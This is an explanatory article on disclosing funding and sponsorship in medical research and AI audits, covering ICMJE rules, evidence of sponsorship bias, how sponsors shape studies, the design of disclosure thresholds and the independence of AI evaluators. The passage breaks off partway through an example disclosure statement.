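# Disclosure of funding and sponsorship in research and audits

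## What funding disclosure is and what it is meant to do

Funding disclosure is a public statement of who paid for a piece of work or supported it in kind. In a journal article, it is usually a line or two at the end naming the company, foundation or government agency that provided the money. Some auditors and some organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish similar statements. Whoever pays for research or an inspection often has a stake in the result. Disclosure is meant to tell readers about that stake, because they cannot allow for it otherwise.

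### Ties, bias and misconduct

Suppose a company makes a blood-pressure pill and pays a university team to compare it with an older one. The company is the study's sponsor, meaning a person or body that pays for or commissions work and has an interest in its result. It may also give in-kind support, such as free pills, a borrowed statistician or time on its computers. If the company sends the money through a foundation or a trade association, the team receives indirect funding, and readers who would have recognised the company's name may not recognise the one listed at the end of the article. The contract may also give the company publication control, a right to delay, edit or block what the team publishes.

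The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, sets out its expectations in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*. An article should name its sources of support and explain what part they played in the design, the analysis, the writing and any restriction on publication, or state that they played none. If a study's sponsor also paid the lead researcher a consulting fee for another project, that fee belongs in a separate declaration of the authors' relationships, not in the funding statement. People often call both of these "disclosure", but a paper can have one complete and the other blank.

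The grant and the fee each create a conflict of interest, which is a tie that could sway a researcher's or auditor's judgement, whether or not it does. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, 2015), written by three former senior editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, stresses that a tie need not sway anyone to be a conflict, a point it takes from a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine. It also cites Dennis Thompson's 1993 argument that conflict rules rest only on the assumption that outsiders often cannot tell which researchers let money influence them, not on the assumption that most do. Editors have not always defined the term this way. In a joint statement of 2001, which the committee's website carries as ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), a conflict existed when a relationship improperly influenced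 somebody's actions. By that definition, a tie that did not bias an author's actions was not a conflict, but under the same rules authors still had to declare any relationship that others might see as a potential one, whether or not they believed it affected their judgement.

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of sponsored work to favour the sponsor more than comparable unsponsored work does. It can be detected across many studies, but not from a single one. Bero (2018), in *Influences on evidence*, cites a 2017 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which studies sponsored by a drug's maker were about 30% more likely to find the drug effective than studies with other sponsors, even though their methods looked similar. The 30% is relative, so if 50 in every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the drug, about 65 in every 100 of the maker's would, and most of those 65 would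 have favoured it whoever paid. The figure alone does not establish the cause, since a maker may fund studies of drugs that it already has good reason to believe in.

ICMJE counts it as misconduct when an author purposely fails to report a relationship that the journal's disclosure form covers. A researcher who hides the pill company's grant has therefore committed misconduct even if every number in the article is right, while one who discloses the grant and reports an honest result only has a tie. Much bias involves no wrongdoing. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that a doctor with a financial reason to prescribe treatment B is more often unsure which treatment is best, sincerely tries to work it out, and judges B to be a little better than it is. They think this is more common than the popular picture of a doctor who knows that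 treatment A is best for the patient and prescribes B for the money.

### Four ways disclosure might protect credibility

Disclosing a sponsor's name does not change the data, so it can protect the credibility of the work only by changing what people do. It could plausibly do this in four ways: readers might discount the work, researchers and sponsors might behave better, outsiders might look harder for errors, and people with conflicts of interest might decline to take part. Any of these effects could occur without the others.

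ICMJE's rationale is closest to discounting: readers must know about a tie to judge for themselves whether it matters. How far they should mark a study down is harder to say. In an invented example, independent studies favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that do not. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a favourable result should then be 80% confident that the drug works. If maker-sponsored studies favour 90% of the drugs that work and 40% of those that do not, the same reader should be only about 69% confident. Readers can learn from a disclosure which pair of rates applies, but not what the rates are.

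Discounting therefore works only if readers notice the disclosure, have some idea of the direction and size of the likely bias, and then adjust for it. Cain and Banker doubt the last step, citing research in which people leaned towards a piece of advice even after a clear warning that it was random. Bero complains that many journals now print pages of company ties without their amount, duration or relevance, which gives readers little basis for judging the bias. The disclosure in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is more helpful because it identifies which of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for two named companies, Irregular and Watertight AI, so a reader knows which chapters to read with more suspicion. The aim itself is also somewhat awkward, because ICMJE expects complete disclosure to help maintain trust in science, while a reader who discounts a particular study trusts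 it less.

Disclosure might also affect research before it is published. A researcher who knows that the company's name will appear beside the results may take more care over them, and the company may ask for fewer favours. This requires someone watching who can tell slanted work from honest work that turned out wrong, and consequences for being caught. Cain and Banker reviewed laboratory experiments in which disclosure improved the advice that paid advisers gave, and found that the experimenters had made cheating unusually easy to spot: advisers knew the range in which the true answer lay, and many were caught giving advice outside it. Slanted research is rarely so easy to identify, and the threat of exposure can do little about bias that researchers do not notice in themselves.

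Disclosure can also help critics decide which studies to check and where to look. A statistician with limited time might sensibly start with a study whose sponsor stood to gain, and look first at choices the sponsor could have influenced, such as the comparison drug or which results to report. This takes skill, motive and material to examine. Bero and colleagues were able to show that drug companies' published trials differed from the versions sent to the US Food and Drug Administration because the regulator held a second record. Without such a record, a critic who knows the sponsor's name may suspect bias but be unable to show it. Critics also need to know what the sponsor did, and Bero warns that a bare funding line may conceal how far the sponsor controlled the question, the design and the decision to publish.

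Finally, some people may prefer to drop a tie, or turn down the work, rather than declare it. This requires that they know the rule before they sign the contract, that they can afford the loss, and that someone without the conflict is available to replace them. Steinbrook and colleagues are fairly optimistic about finding replacements. Two of them ran the *New England Journal* under a rule that barred conflicted authors from writing editorials and reviews, and they found it sometimes difficult but nearly always possible to recruit good authors who had no conflict. The editors who issued the 2001 ICMJE statement were much less optimistic about clinical trials. They described investigators who accepted contracts with no access to the raw data because the sponsor would find somebody else if they refused. In 2000, private contract research firms received 60% of the drug industry's research grants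 in the United States. Readers are no better off if a careful team turns down a study and a more compliant one takes it.

All four routes depend on the disclosure being true and reasonably complete, which someone has to check.

### How an audit differs from a study

An AI audit is an outside check of a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard or law. The developers discussed here are mostly frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. AI evaluators are outside organisations that test those models or review the developers' safety practices, and not all of their work is auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve that term for rigorous third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information.

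Someone who distrusts the pill study can read its methods, and a rival team can buy the pill and run the trial again. A customer, insurer or regulator who distrusts an audit usually cannot do either, because the evidence is confidential, often with good reason, to protect security or trade secrets. People commission audits so that an expert can examine such material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. The reader has only that conclusion, a summary of how the auditor reached it, and whatever is known about the auditor.

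The subject of an audit also has more power over the people examining it. It often pays them, and in AI it usually also decides what they may see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, and that the public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model before release and got four. The voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

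Medicine differs only in degree, since drug companies have also withheld data and buried results. But a journal editor can refuse a trial whose sponsor controlled the data, whereas an evaluator who refuses a developer's terms may not see the model at all. Brundage and colleagues think it essential, but not sufficient, that an auditor's payment should not depend on the findings, because the auditor may still feel that future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. Access is thus a tie to the developer even where no money changes hands. Developers' control over access also weakens some of the ways disclosure might help. Critics cannot search for errors in evidence they are not allowed to see, and few people could replace an evaluator who withdraws. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialist workforce is probably a few hundred people.

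### From medical journals to AI

Medical journals began to require disclosure in the 1980s, as ties between universities and industry multiplied. Arnold Relman, then editor in chief of the *New England Journal*, introduced the first conflict-of-interest policy at a major medical journal in 1984, and ICMJE issued a statement a year later. Krimsky and Rothenberg (2001) found that only about 16% of 1,396 highly ranked scientific and biomedical journals had a policy in 1997. In the 181 journals with policies that they examined, 327 of 61,134 research articles (0.5%) disclosed an author's personal financial interest. *Declaring financial competing interests* (Hussain and Smith, 2001) found declarations in 52 of 3,642 articles from five leading medical journals, 38 of them from 1999, the latest year in the sample. Neither count includes plain statements of who funded the study. Krimsky and Rothenberg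 concluded that poor compliance was a likelier explanation for the low rate than a lack of interests to declare. An earlier pilot study by Krimsky's group had found that 34% of 789 articles had a lead author with a relevant financial interest. In a 2001 statement, the ICMJE editors began to require details of the sponsor's role as well, and refused to publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. In 2009 ICMJE journals adopted a common form, described in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*.

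Technology researchers took up these habits unevenly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that authors vary in whether they declare past funding, privileged access to data or collaboration with a company. At the start of 2025, many researchers learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which it had just reported a record score. That July, a commentary in Tech Policy Press warned that many organisations assessing AI models were small enough to become financially dependent on the models' developers.

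The question became urgent when demand for the evaluators' services suddenly rose. After a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document at the White House on 29 September 2026. Among other things, it committed their companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or to whom they would report. Anthropic had by then announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other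 companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release mentioned this possible conflict.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit and one of the best-known evaluators of AI models. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported that METR had raised $71 million in donations in six months and says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their staff. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, nevertheless questioned its links to people and investors around Anthropic. METR itself had disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, which a list of donors would not show.

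## How a sponsor can shape results

A sponsor can influence a study at any point from the choice of question to the decision to publish, often without anyone falsifying data. How much readers can learn from a funding statement depends on when that influence occurred. Most of the evidence on sponsor influence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare many trials of similar products.

### How far sponsored results differ

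The 30% figure that Bero cites comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues. They gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with those with other sponsors. The companies' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

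Reviewers commonly score trials on a standard list of risks of bias, such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random and whether many dropped out. Sponsored studies did no worse on these measures, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is receiving which treatment. A reader who checks only whether researchers ran a trial properly will therefore miss whatever makes sponsored trials more favourable.

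*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tested whether sponsored trials favor the sponsor's drug simply because companies mostly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. This is plausible because a late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, but a better drug should also win when somebody else pays. The paper checked this in 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding.

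Across all comparisons of the same two drugs, a drug's advantage looked 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved (0.17 standard deviations, against an average advantage of 0.35). Oostrom also found that companies tend to test more effective drugs, so the innocent explanation was partly right, and that they choose weaker competitors. A crude comparison like Cochrane's mixes both of these with any other bias. Sponsored trials also tend to come earlier in a drug's life, and allowing for that reduced the effect to 0.14 standard deviations. The result rests mainly on antidepressants. For antipsychotics alone, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

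### Choice of question

A sponsor that funds only certain questions can skew a field's research even if every answer is correct. In a sample of 213 randomised nutrition trials, Bero and colleagues found that 67% of those sponsored by food companies tested changes in specific nutrients, which a company can add to a product and advertise. Trials with other funding covered diet at different levels, including whole foods and combinations of foods.

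In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined whether industry ties were linked to the topics of 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, joint work or employment. The articles fell into five topic clusters, and these ties should have been about equally common in each if the companies had no effect on topics. Ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation, much of which concerned users' decisions to pass on false headlines, and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern is consistent with companies steering attention from their products to their users, but it does not prove that they do. The other three clusters showed no such difference,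 including mental health, where the companies might seem to have the most to lose.

Somebody has to survey the whole field, noting who sponsored each study, to find the questions that nobody paid to have researched. Naming the funder of each article would not show a reader these gaps.

### Choice of researcher

Sponsors also choose which researchers to work with, and may pay them personally as well as fund their trials. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in leading clinical journals in 2013. They searched for personal ties between each trial's first and last authors and the drug's maker, such as consulting fees, speaking fees, travel costs and shares. Of the 132 trials with such a tie, 78% had a positive result, compared with 52% of the 63 trials without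 one.

After adjustment for funding source, the odds ratio for a positive result was 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). Odds are the chance of a positive result divided by the chance of a negative one, so this does not mean that positive results were 3.57 times as likely. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a substantial difference. Adjusting for sample size, type of comparator and other features of the trials hardly changed the estimate.

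Industry funding, by contrast, had no clear association with positive results in the adjusted analysis, Lundh noted in an editorial reported in Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators Financial Ties Come Under Close Scrutiny*. This result is hard to interpret because funding and personal ties usually went together, with 84% of the industry-funded trials having a tie. Of the trials with no industry funding, 31% also had a tie, which their funding statements would not have revealed.

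The pattern does not appear in every field. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials in Hand Surgery* covered 178 trials and found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. A study like that of Ahn and colleagues also cannot establish that the payments changed anybody's behaviour, because companies may have hired researchers who already thought well of the drug.

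Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that hiring of this kind can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone. Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors prescribed widely in the hope of preventing heart attacks. Cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

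Drug companies funded the quicker research. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to investigate more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, who had held the same views before he worked with the companies, kept his funding, published many papers and became influential. In 1989, a large trial found that the drugs substantially increased the risk of death. By one estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

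Morganroth might still have been unconsciously swayed by the money. To show that the mechanism works without such influence, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose judgement money cannot affect. Each chooses between giving a drug, which truly succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. In every round, they try the option they currently believe is better, usually 50 to 100 times, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

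The researchers' methods differ, however. For each researcher, the program draws each option's success rate at random from a normal distribution around the true rate. A researcher who counts a suppressed heartbeat as a success might therefore see the drug succeed 52% of the time and report that honestly. Each round, there is a 2% chance that a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the methods of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of the trials run per round by all the potential teachers.

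The sponsor then funds every researcher whose method exaggerates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. If the margin is three percentage points, the sponsor funds anyone whose method gives a success rate above 48%. The money only pays for extra trials. Suppose 19 researchers remain after one leaves, and each runs 75 trials a round. Each has about a 5% chance of passing on their methods to the newcomer. If the sponsor pays for one of them to run 100 more trials, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%, and colleagues also see more of their results.

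In the simulation, even modest funding from an industry sponsor made the field significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced the chance further. The sponsor had no effect if all researchers used the same methods, because it could not select researchers whose methods favoured it. Adding a public funder made the field even less likely to reach the right answer when that funder supported the most productive researchers, because the sponsor's money had already made its chosen researchers productive. Public funding helped when the funder ignored industry-funded trials.

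A simulation can show that this could happen, but not how often it does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that the best-connected 10% of their 1,210 authors accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration, a pattern that selection might produce. But some concentration was inevitable because about four in five authors had no company ties, and companies may simply seek out prominent people.

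A funding statement is little help against industrial selection, in which companies fund researchers whose existing methods favor their products. A researcher in Morganroth's position could name the company and truthfully add that it had not changed his methods. Measuring how well a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats also became the default for researchers without industry money, whose papers had no industry sponsor to disclose.

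### Design and comparator

A company can make its product look better by testing it against a weak competitor or in the patients most likely to benefit. It can also make a rival product look worse. Oostrom describes a 1996 meta-analysis with no company sponsor that concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's keenest advocates did not expect it to help such patients, so both findings could be correct.

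The choice of what to measure can also shape results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* discusses a study in which X, then called Twitter, tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced engagement with misleading posts. The researchers measured the reduction only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. If they had counted sharing both before and after the note, they would have reached a very different conclusion.

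How much of the overall sponsorship effect comes from design is unclear. Oostrom estimated that features such as dose, trial length and patients' age explained about 4% of it, but the uncertainty range extended to 45%, and the data did not cover every feature that might matter. The estimate also excludes any effect from the choice of competitor, because the comparison held that choice fixed.

Knowing the sponsor's name is perhaps most useful for judging a study's design, because the comparator, the patients and the outcome normally appear in the article. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting randomised trials, recommends disclosing conflicts of interest partly so that readers can judge whether the comparator and the criteria for admitting patients were relevant. But readers also need to know the subject well enough to recognise an unfair comparison, and they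 will rarely learn which fairer designs the sponsor rejected.

### Access to data

A company that holds the data can limit what outsiders can find. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a collaboration between Meta and the nonprofit Center for Open Science in which four laboratories were to receive data about teenage users but could not ask what content those users had seen. Meta's own staff had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories could not have detected a harm of that kind.

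Missing data can mislead even when nobody intends it. Researchers in Social Science One, an earlier programme for sharing Facebook's data, had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences had been identified. There is no sign that Facebook omitted them on purpose, but the researchers had no independent data to check against.

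Access to data is a form of in-kind support, so a disclosure statement that lists only grants would omit it. Even if the statement thanked Meta for the data, readers would learn little unless it also listed what Meta had withheld.

### Analysis and the wording of conclusions

Once the results are in, researchers can still choose which outcomes to emphasise and which statistical tests to apply. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares two standards in research on Meta's platforms. An internal study of benefits to users' well-being counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect.) A later collaboration with academics, on possible harms to the 2020 US election, found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. Correcting for the number of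 outcomes tested, which is normal good practice, raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. Even the corrected result would have counted as significant in the study of benefits.

Bero and colleagues compared published drug trials with the versions sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. They found 41 main outcomes missing from the articles, none of them favourable to the drug, and 15 outcomes that appeared only in the articles, all of them favourable. Because companies had sponsored all the trials, the comparison cannot show whether other researchers do the same. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in the risk of selective outcome reporting. Naming the company would give a critic a reason to look for missing outcomes, but would not show which ones were missing.

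Authors can also describe an unimpressive result in enthusiastic terms. The Cochrane reviewers found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they matched in 90 of every 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. But the evidence is mixed. Bero and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of "spin", the practice of presenting results more favourably than they deserve. Nine of those studies had looked for a link with sponsors or conflicts of interest, and the reviewers detected no difference, possibly because spin was common everywhere, with a median rate of 58% among controlled trials. Careful readers can catch spin without knowing who paid, by comparing the conclusion with the results, though the sponsor's name may prompt them to check.

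### Publication control

Finally, a sponsor can decide whether to publish a study. A company that runs its own trials can leave them unpublished. When it hires academics, it may need a contract to do this, and Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, say that agreements limiting academic authors' independence are common. Pfizer and Parke-Davis tested the drug gabapentin for unapproved uses, and internal documents show that executives told staff to publish trials with positive results and not to publish those with negative ones. Bero and colleagues traced 20 of the gabapentin trials and found that only 12 had been published.

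A company that publishes only its successful trials can get a favourable article about a useless drug, even if every trial is honest. Suppose it runs five trials, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, in which the drug appears to work by luck. The chance that all five correctly show no effect is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one apparent success to publish. With 14 trials, that chance rises to about 51%.

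No one in this example has lied. The researchers followed sound methods, the article reports what they found, and its funding statement correctly names the company. The successful trial could pass every item on a standard risk-of-bias checklist, because the problem is in the four trials that were never published. Without published articles, those trials have no funding statements for readers to check.

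If the drug worked and each trial had an 80% chance of detecting this, the probability of exactly one success in five trials would be about 0.6%. If the drug was useless, the probability would be about 20%. A reader who saw all five results should therefore take them together as strong evidence against the drug, whereas a reader who saw only the article reporting the success would take it as evidence in favour.

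Oostrom found that unpublished trials probably account for much of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drugs. Better results made publication considerably more likely for sponsored drugs, but the relationship was weak for unsponsored ones. Only 23% of 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the sample, which suggests that roughly four trials were run for every one included. If the missing trials resembled the known unpublished ones, including them would reduce the sponsorship effect by about 90%. This rough estimate has large margins of error, and a more cautious version gives about 50%.

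A public register at least lets readers see that the other trials exist. In 2005, journals following ICMJE rules began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, and Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards. Registration may not account for the whole decrease, because other rules and habits also changed in this period, including a 2007 US law that required companies to report results.

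## Deciding what must be disclosed

Anyone writing a disclosure rule has to decide which ties count, how large and recent they must be, whose ties matter and who will see the disclosures. The sensible choices depend on how the recipients will use the information, and four existing rules serve quite different recipients.

The disclosure form that ICMJE offers to medical journals is meant to inform readers. *The new ICMJE disclosure form* (Baethge, 2022) notes that the current version took effect in June 2021. The US Public Health Service rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018), requires researchers to disclose to their employers. Institutions with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its sister agencies must collect disclosures of their researchers' financial interests and deal with any interests that could bias the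 work. The government first issued the rule in 1995 and revised it in 2011. The research institute RAND applies the revised version in a procedure that took effect in July 2026 (*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research*, 2026).

Open Payments is a public register of what drug and device companies give to US doctors, some other health professionals and teaching hospitals. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it and publishes the reporting limits in *Data Collection*. *Declaration of interests*, from the large public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), is guidance for the people who assess grant applications. It is meant to keep assessors with conflicts of interest away from decisions.

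| Rule | Smallest tie that counts | Period | Relatives | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | No minimum | Since planning began for support of the study; 36 months for other ties | No question | The journal, for its readers |
| Public Health Service rule | More than $5,000 in pay and shares from one listed company; any shares in a private company | 12 months for pay | Spouse and dependent children | The employer |
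| Open Payments, 2026 | $13.82, or any amount once the year's total passes $138.13 | Each calendar year | Ownership stakes of doctors' immediate families | The public |
| UKRI guidance | More than £5,000 a year from the applicant's organisation; any shares in a company named in the application | Three years for former supervisors and managers | Any personal relationship with someone named in the application | UKRI staff |

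### Which ties count

The ICMJE form has 13 items, including grants, consulting fees, patents, shares and unpaid seats on boards. Two cover in-kind support. Authors must report any study materials, medical writing or publication fees provided for the article itself, and any equipment, drugs, gifts or services they received from a related company for other purposes. No item mentions data, computing or access to a product that outsiders cannot otherwise examine. Authors who depend on a company for these would have to think to list them under "other services" or "other interests", so a rule for a field that depends on such help should name them.

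The Public Health Service rule mostly concerns money that reaches researchers personally, through pay, shares, income from inventions and sponsored travel. A $6,000 consulting fee counts, but a company's $2 million grant to the university for the researcher's laboratory does not, although the researcher may care far more about the grant. The rule also excludes royalties that the university pays its own staff, so a scientist whose university licenses their invention to a drug company can receive part of that company's payments without having to declare it.

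NIH collects information about outside research support separately, in a part of the grant application called Other Support. The Cancer Letter's *To combat IP theft, NIH strengthens disclosure requirements for grant recipients* (2022) reported that researchers would have to give more specific details of money and resources, and provide copies of their contracts with foreign institutions. NIH may therefore know about free equipment that a laboratory's articles don't mention.

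Shares deserve stricter treatment than fees because a study's result may change what the shares are worth, while a consultant keeps the fee whatever the study finds. This is especially true of shares in a small private company with one product. Shares in private companies are also hard to value, and the $5,000 minimum for disclosure does not apply to them.

### Setting the money threshold

A threshold spares people from reporting trivial sums, but it may also let them leave larger totals unreported. The $5,000 limit applies to each company separately, so a researcher who took $4,500 from each of four makers of blood-pressure pills would receive $18,000 and have nothing to declare to the university. On the ICMJE form, the researcher would have to list all four companies but not the amounts, so readers could not distinguish these fees from fees of $100,000 each.

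Open Payments has a second, annual limit to catch small gifts that add up. Ten $13 lunches total $130, and the company need not report any of them. An eleventh brings the total to $143, above the 2026 limit, so the company must report all eleven. This rule is practical for companies because they keep accounts of what they spend, but few researchers could reconstruct a year of lunches.

The threshold can also depend on how close the tie is. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) applies a $5,000 limit to shares in a listed company that sponsors the researcher's work, and a $100,000 limit if the company's business is only related to the researcher's job. This seems better than a single figure, because a modest holding in one of the hundreds of companies in the same industry is usually not worth knowing about unless that company is the sponsor. Most rules also exempt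 mutual funds whose investments the researcher does not control.

### How far back, and how far forward

On the ICMJE form, authors must report support for the work itself with no time limit, but other ties only from the past 36 months. In a long study, this can leave out ties that existed during planning. Suppose researchers plan a trial in 2020 and submit the article at the end of 2026. One of them consulted for the drug's maker from 2019 to 2022, while the team was choosing the comparison drug. The researcher would not have to report that tie, although it existed when it could have done the most harm. A rule could cover such ties by starting the reporting period three years before planning began.

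Promised jobs are harder for disclosure rules to cover. The Public Health Service rule counts pay received in the previous 12 months, so a job offer from a publicly traded company does not count until the company pays the researcher. An earlier version of the parallel rule for research contracts (Code of Federal Regulations, 2007) handled promised jobs better because it exempted payments only if researchers did not expect them to exceed $10,000 over the next 12 months. UKRI's assessors must declare if they stand to gain financially or professionally from a particular outcome, which would include a job that depended on that outcome.

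Companies can also reward researchers after a study ends. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.54.2 Definitions* (2025) reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration's disclosure rule, whose disclosure period extends to one year after the study's completion. Authors can hardly declare future payments in a journal article, but they can declare job offers, negotiations and agreed future work, and promise to update their statement.

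### Whose ties

ICMJE's first common disclosure form, introduced in 2009 in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*, required authors to report the financial ties of their spouses and children under 18, as well as relevant non-financial ties of their own. The responses were largely negative. *Towards more uniform conflict disclosures* (Drazen, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2010) explains that people found it immensely difficult to define competing interests beyond direct payments to an author or the author's institution, and that some questioned the ethics of asking about non-financial ties. The editors replaced the questions about family and non-financial ties with a single open one about anything else that readers might think had influenced the work. They acknowledged that this left authors to identify such ties themselves.

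The current form still has no question about relatives. However, gains on a spouse's shares usually benefit the whole household, and the Public Health Service rule treats those shares like the researcher's own. RAND goes further and includes domestic partners and other household members. Employers can ask for this information more easily than journals can, because employers do not publish most of the answers.

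Authors can also have ties through their institutions. They are to note on the ICMJE form whether a payment went to them or to their institution, so the form covers research grants that the Public Health Service rule leaves out. But neither the form nor the rule requires a university to declare its own investments in the sponsor.

A journal also needs rules for its reviewers and editors, who can have the same conflicts as authors. ICMJE expects reviewers to tell the editor about their ties, and editors to publish their own ties regularly.

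### How far up the funding chain

An author may honestly name a foundation as the funder without knowing that a company provided most of the foundation's money. On the ICMJE form, authors list the organisations they have a relationship with, but the form has no question about who funds those organisations.

Open Payments deals with this by requiring the company to report. The company knows where it sent the money, whereas the recipient may know only which intermediary passed it on. According to CMS's *Data Overview*, the register includes payments that reach a doctor through an intermediary, such as a medical society, and payments that a doctor directs to someone else. For 2025, 1,833 companies reported 17.07 million records totaling $14.67 billion, of which $9.50 billion was for research.

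Most fields have no such register, so the rule has to rely on recipients to find out where their funding came from. Requiring authors to disclose every donor to every intermediary would be impractical and often uninformative, since a large charity may have thousands of donors. A workable rule would require authors to ask the intermediary whether anyone gave it money specifically for this work, and whether any company with an interest in the result provides a substantial share of its income. If the intermediary refuses to answer, the authors can report that too.

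### Where and when the statement appears

Readers need the disclosure statement at the same time as the findings. Authors submit the ICMJE form to the journal, which can publish it with the article or provide the information in another way. If the journal posts the form separately, few people may open it, so the article itself should at least state the tie to the sponsor, preferably near the abstract.

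A public register is usually too slow for this purpose. CMS publishes each year's records by 30 June of the following year, so a payment made in January 2026 might not appear until June 2027. Companies may also ask to delay publication of some research payments for up to four calendar years. Registers are more useful for checking a disclosure later.

Disclosure should come before the work begins if someone can still remove the conflict. Researchers covered by the Public Health Service rule must declare their interests before they apply for a grant. At RAND, they must also update the declaration every year and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest. RAND can then appoint an independent monitor, take the researcher off part of the project or require them to sell shares. UKRI asks potential reviewers to declare any conflict when it invites them, and discards a review if it learns of a conflict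 afterwards.

### The sponsor's part in the work

The sponsor's name shows readers who had a motive to influence the work, but not whether the sponsor chose the comparison drug, held the data or could stop publication. A sponsor that held the data, for example, may never have shown the authors an unfavourable outcome.

ICMJE asks authors to state whether they had access to the data, how much, and whether they still have it. Editors may ask to see the study contract in confidence, which is the most direct way to check whether the sponsor controls publication. ICMJE guidance (2026) recommends that research agreements expressly give authors access to the supporting data. When academics work with company staff, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis.

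Suppose a university team compares a new blood-pressure pill from an invented company, Northmoor, with an older pill. A bare acknowledgement might be:

> The Alder Heart Foundation supported this work.

A full statement might be:

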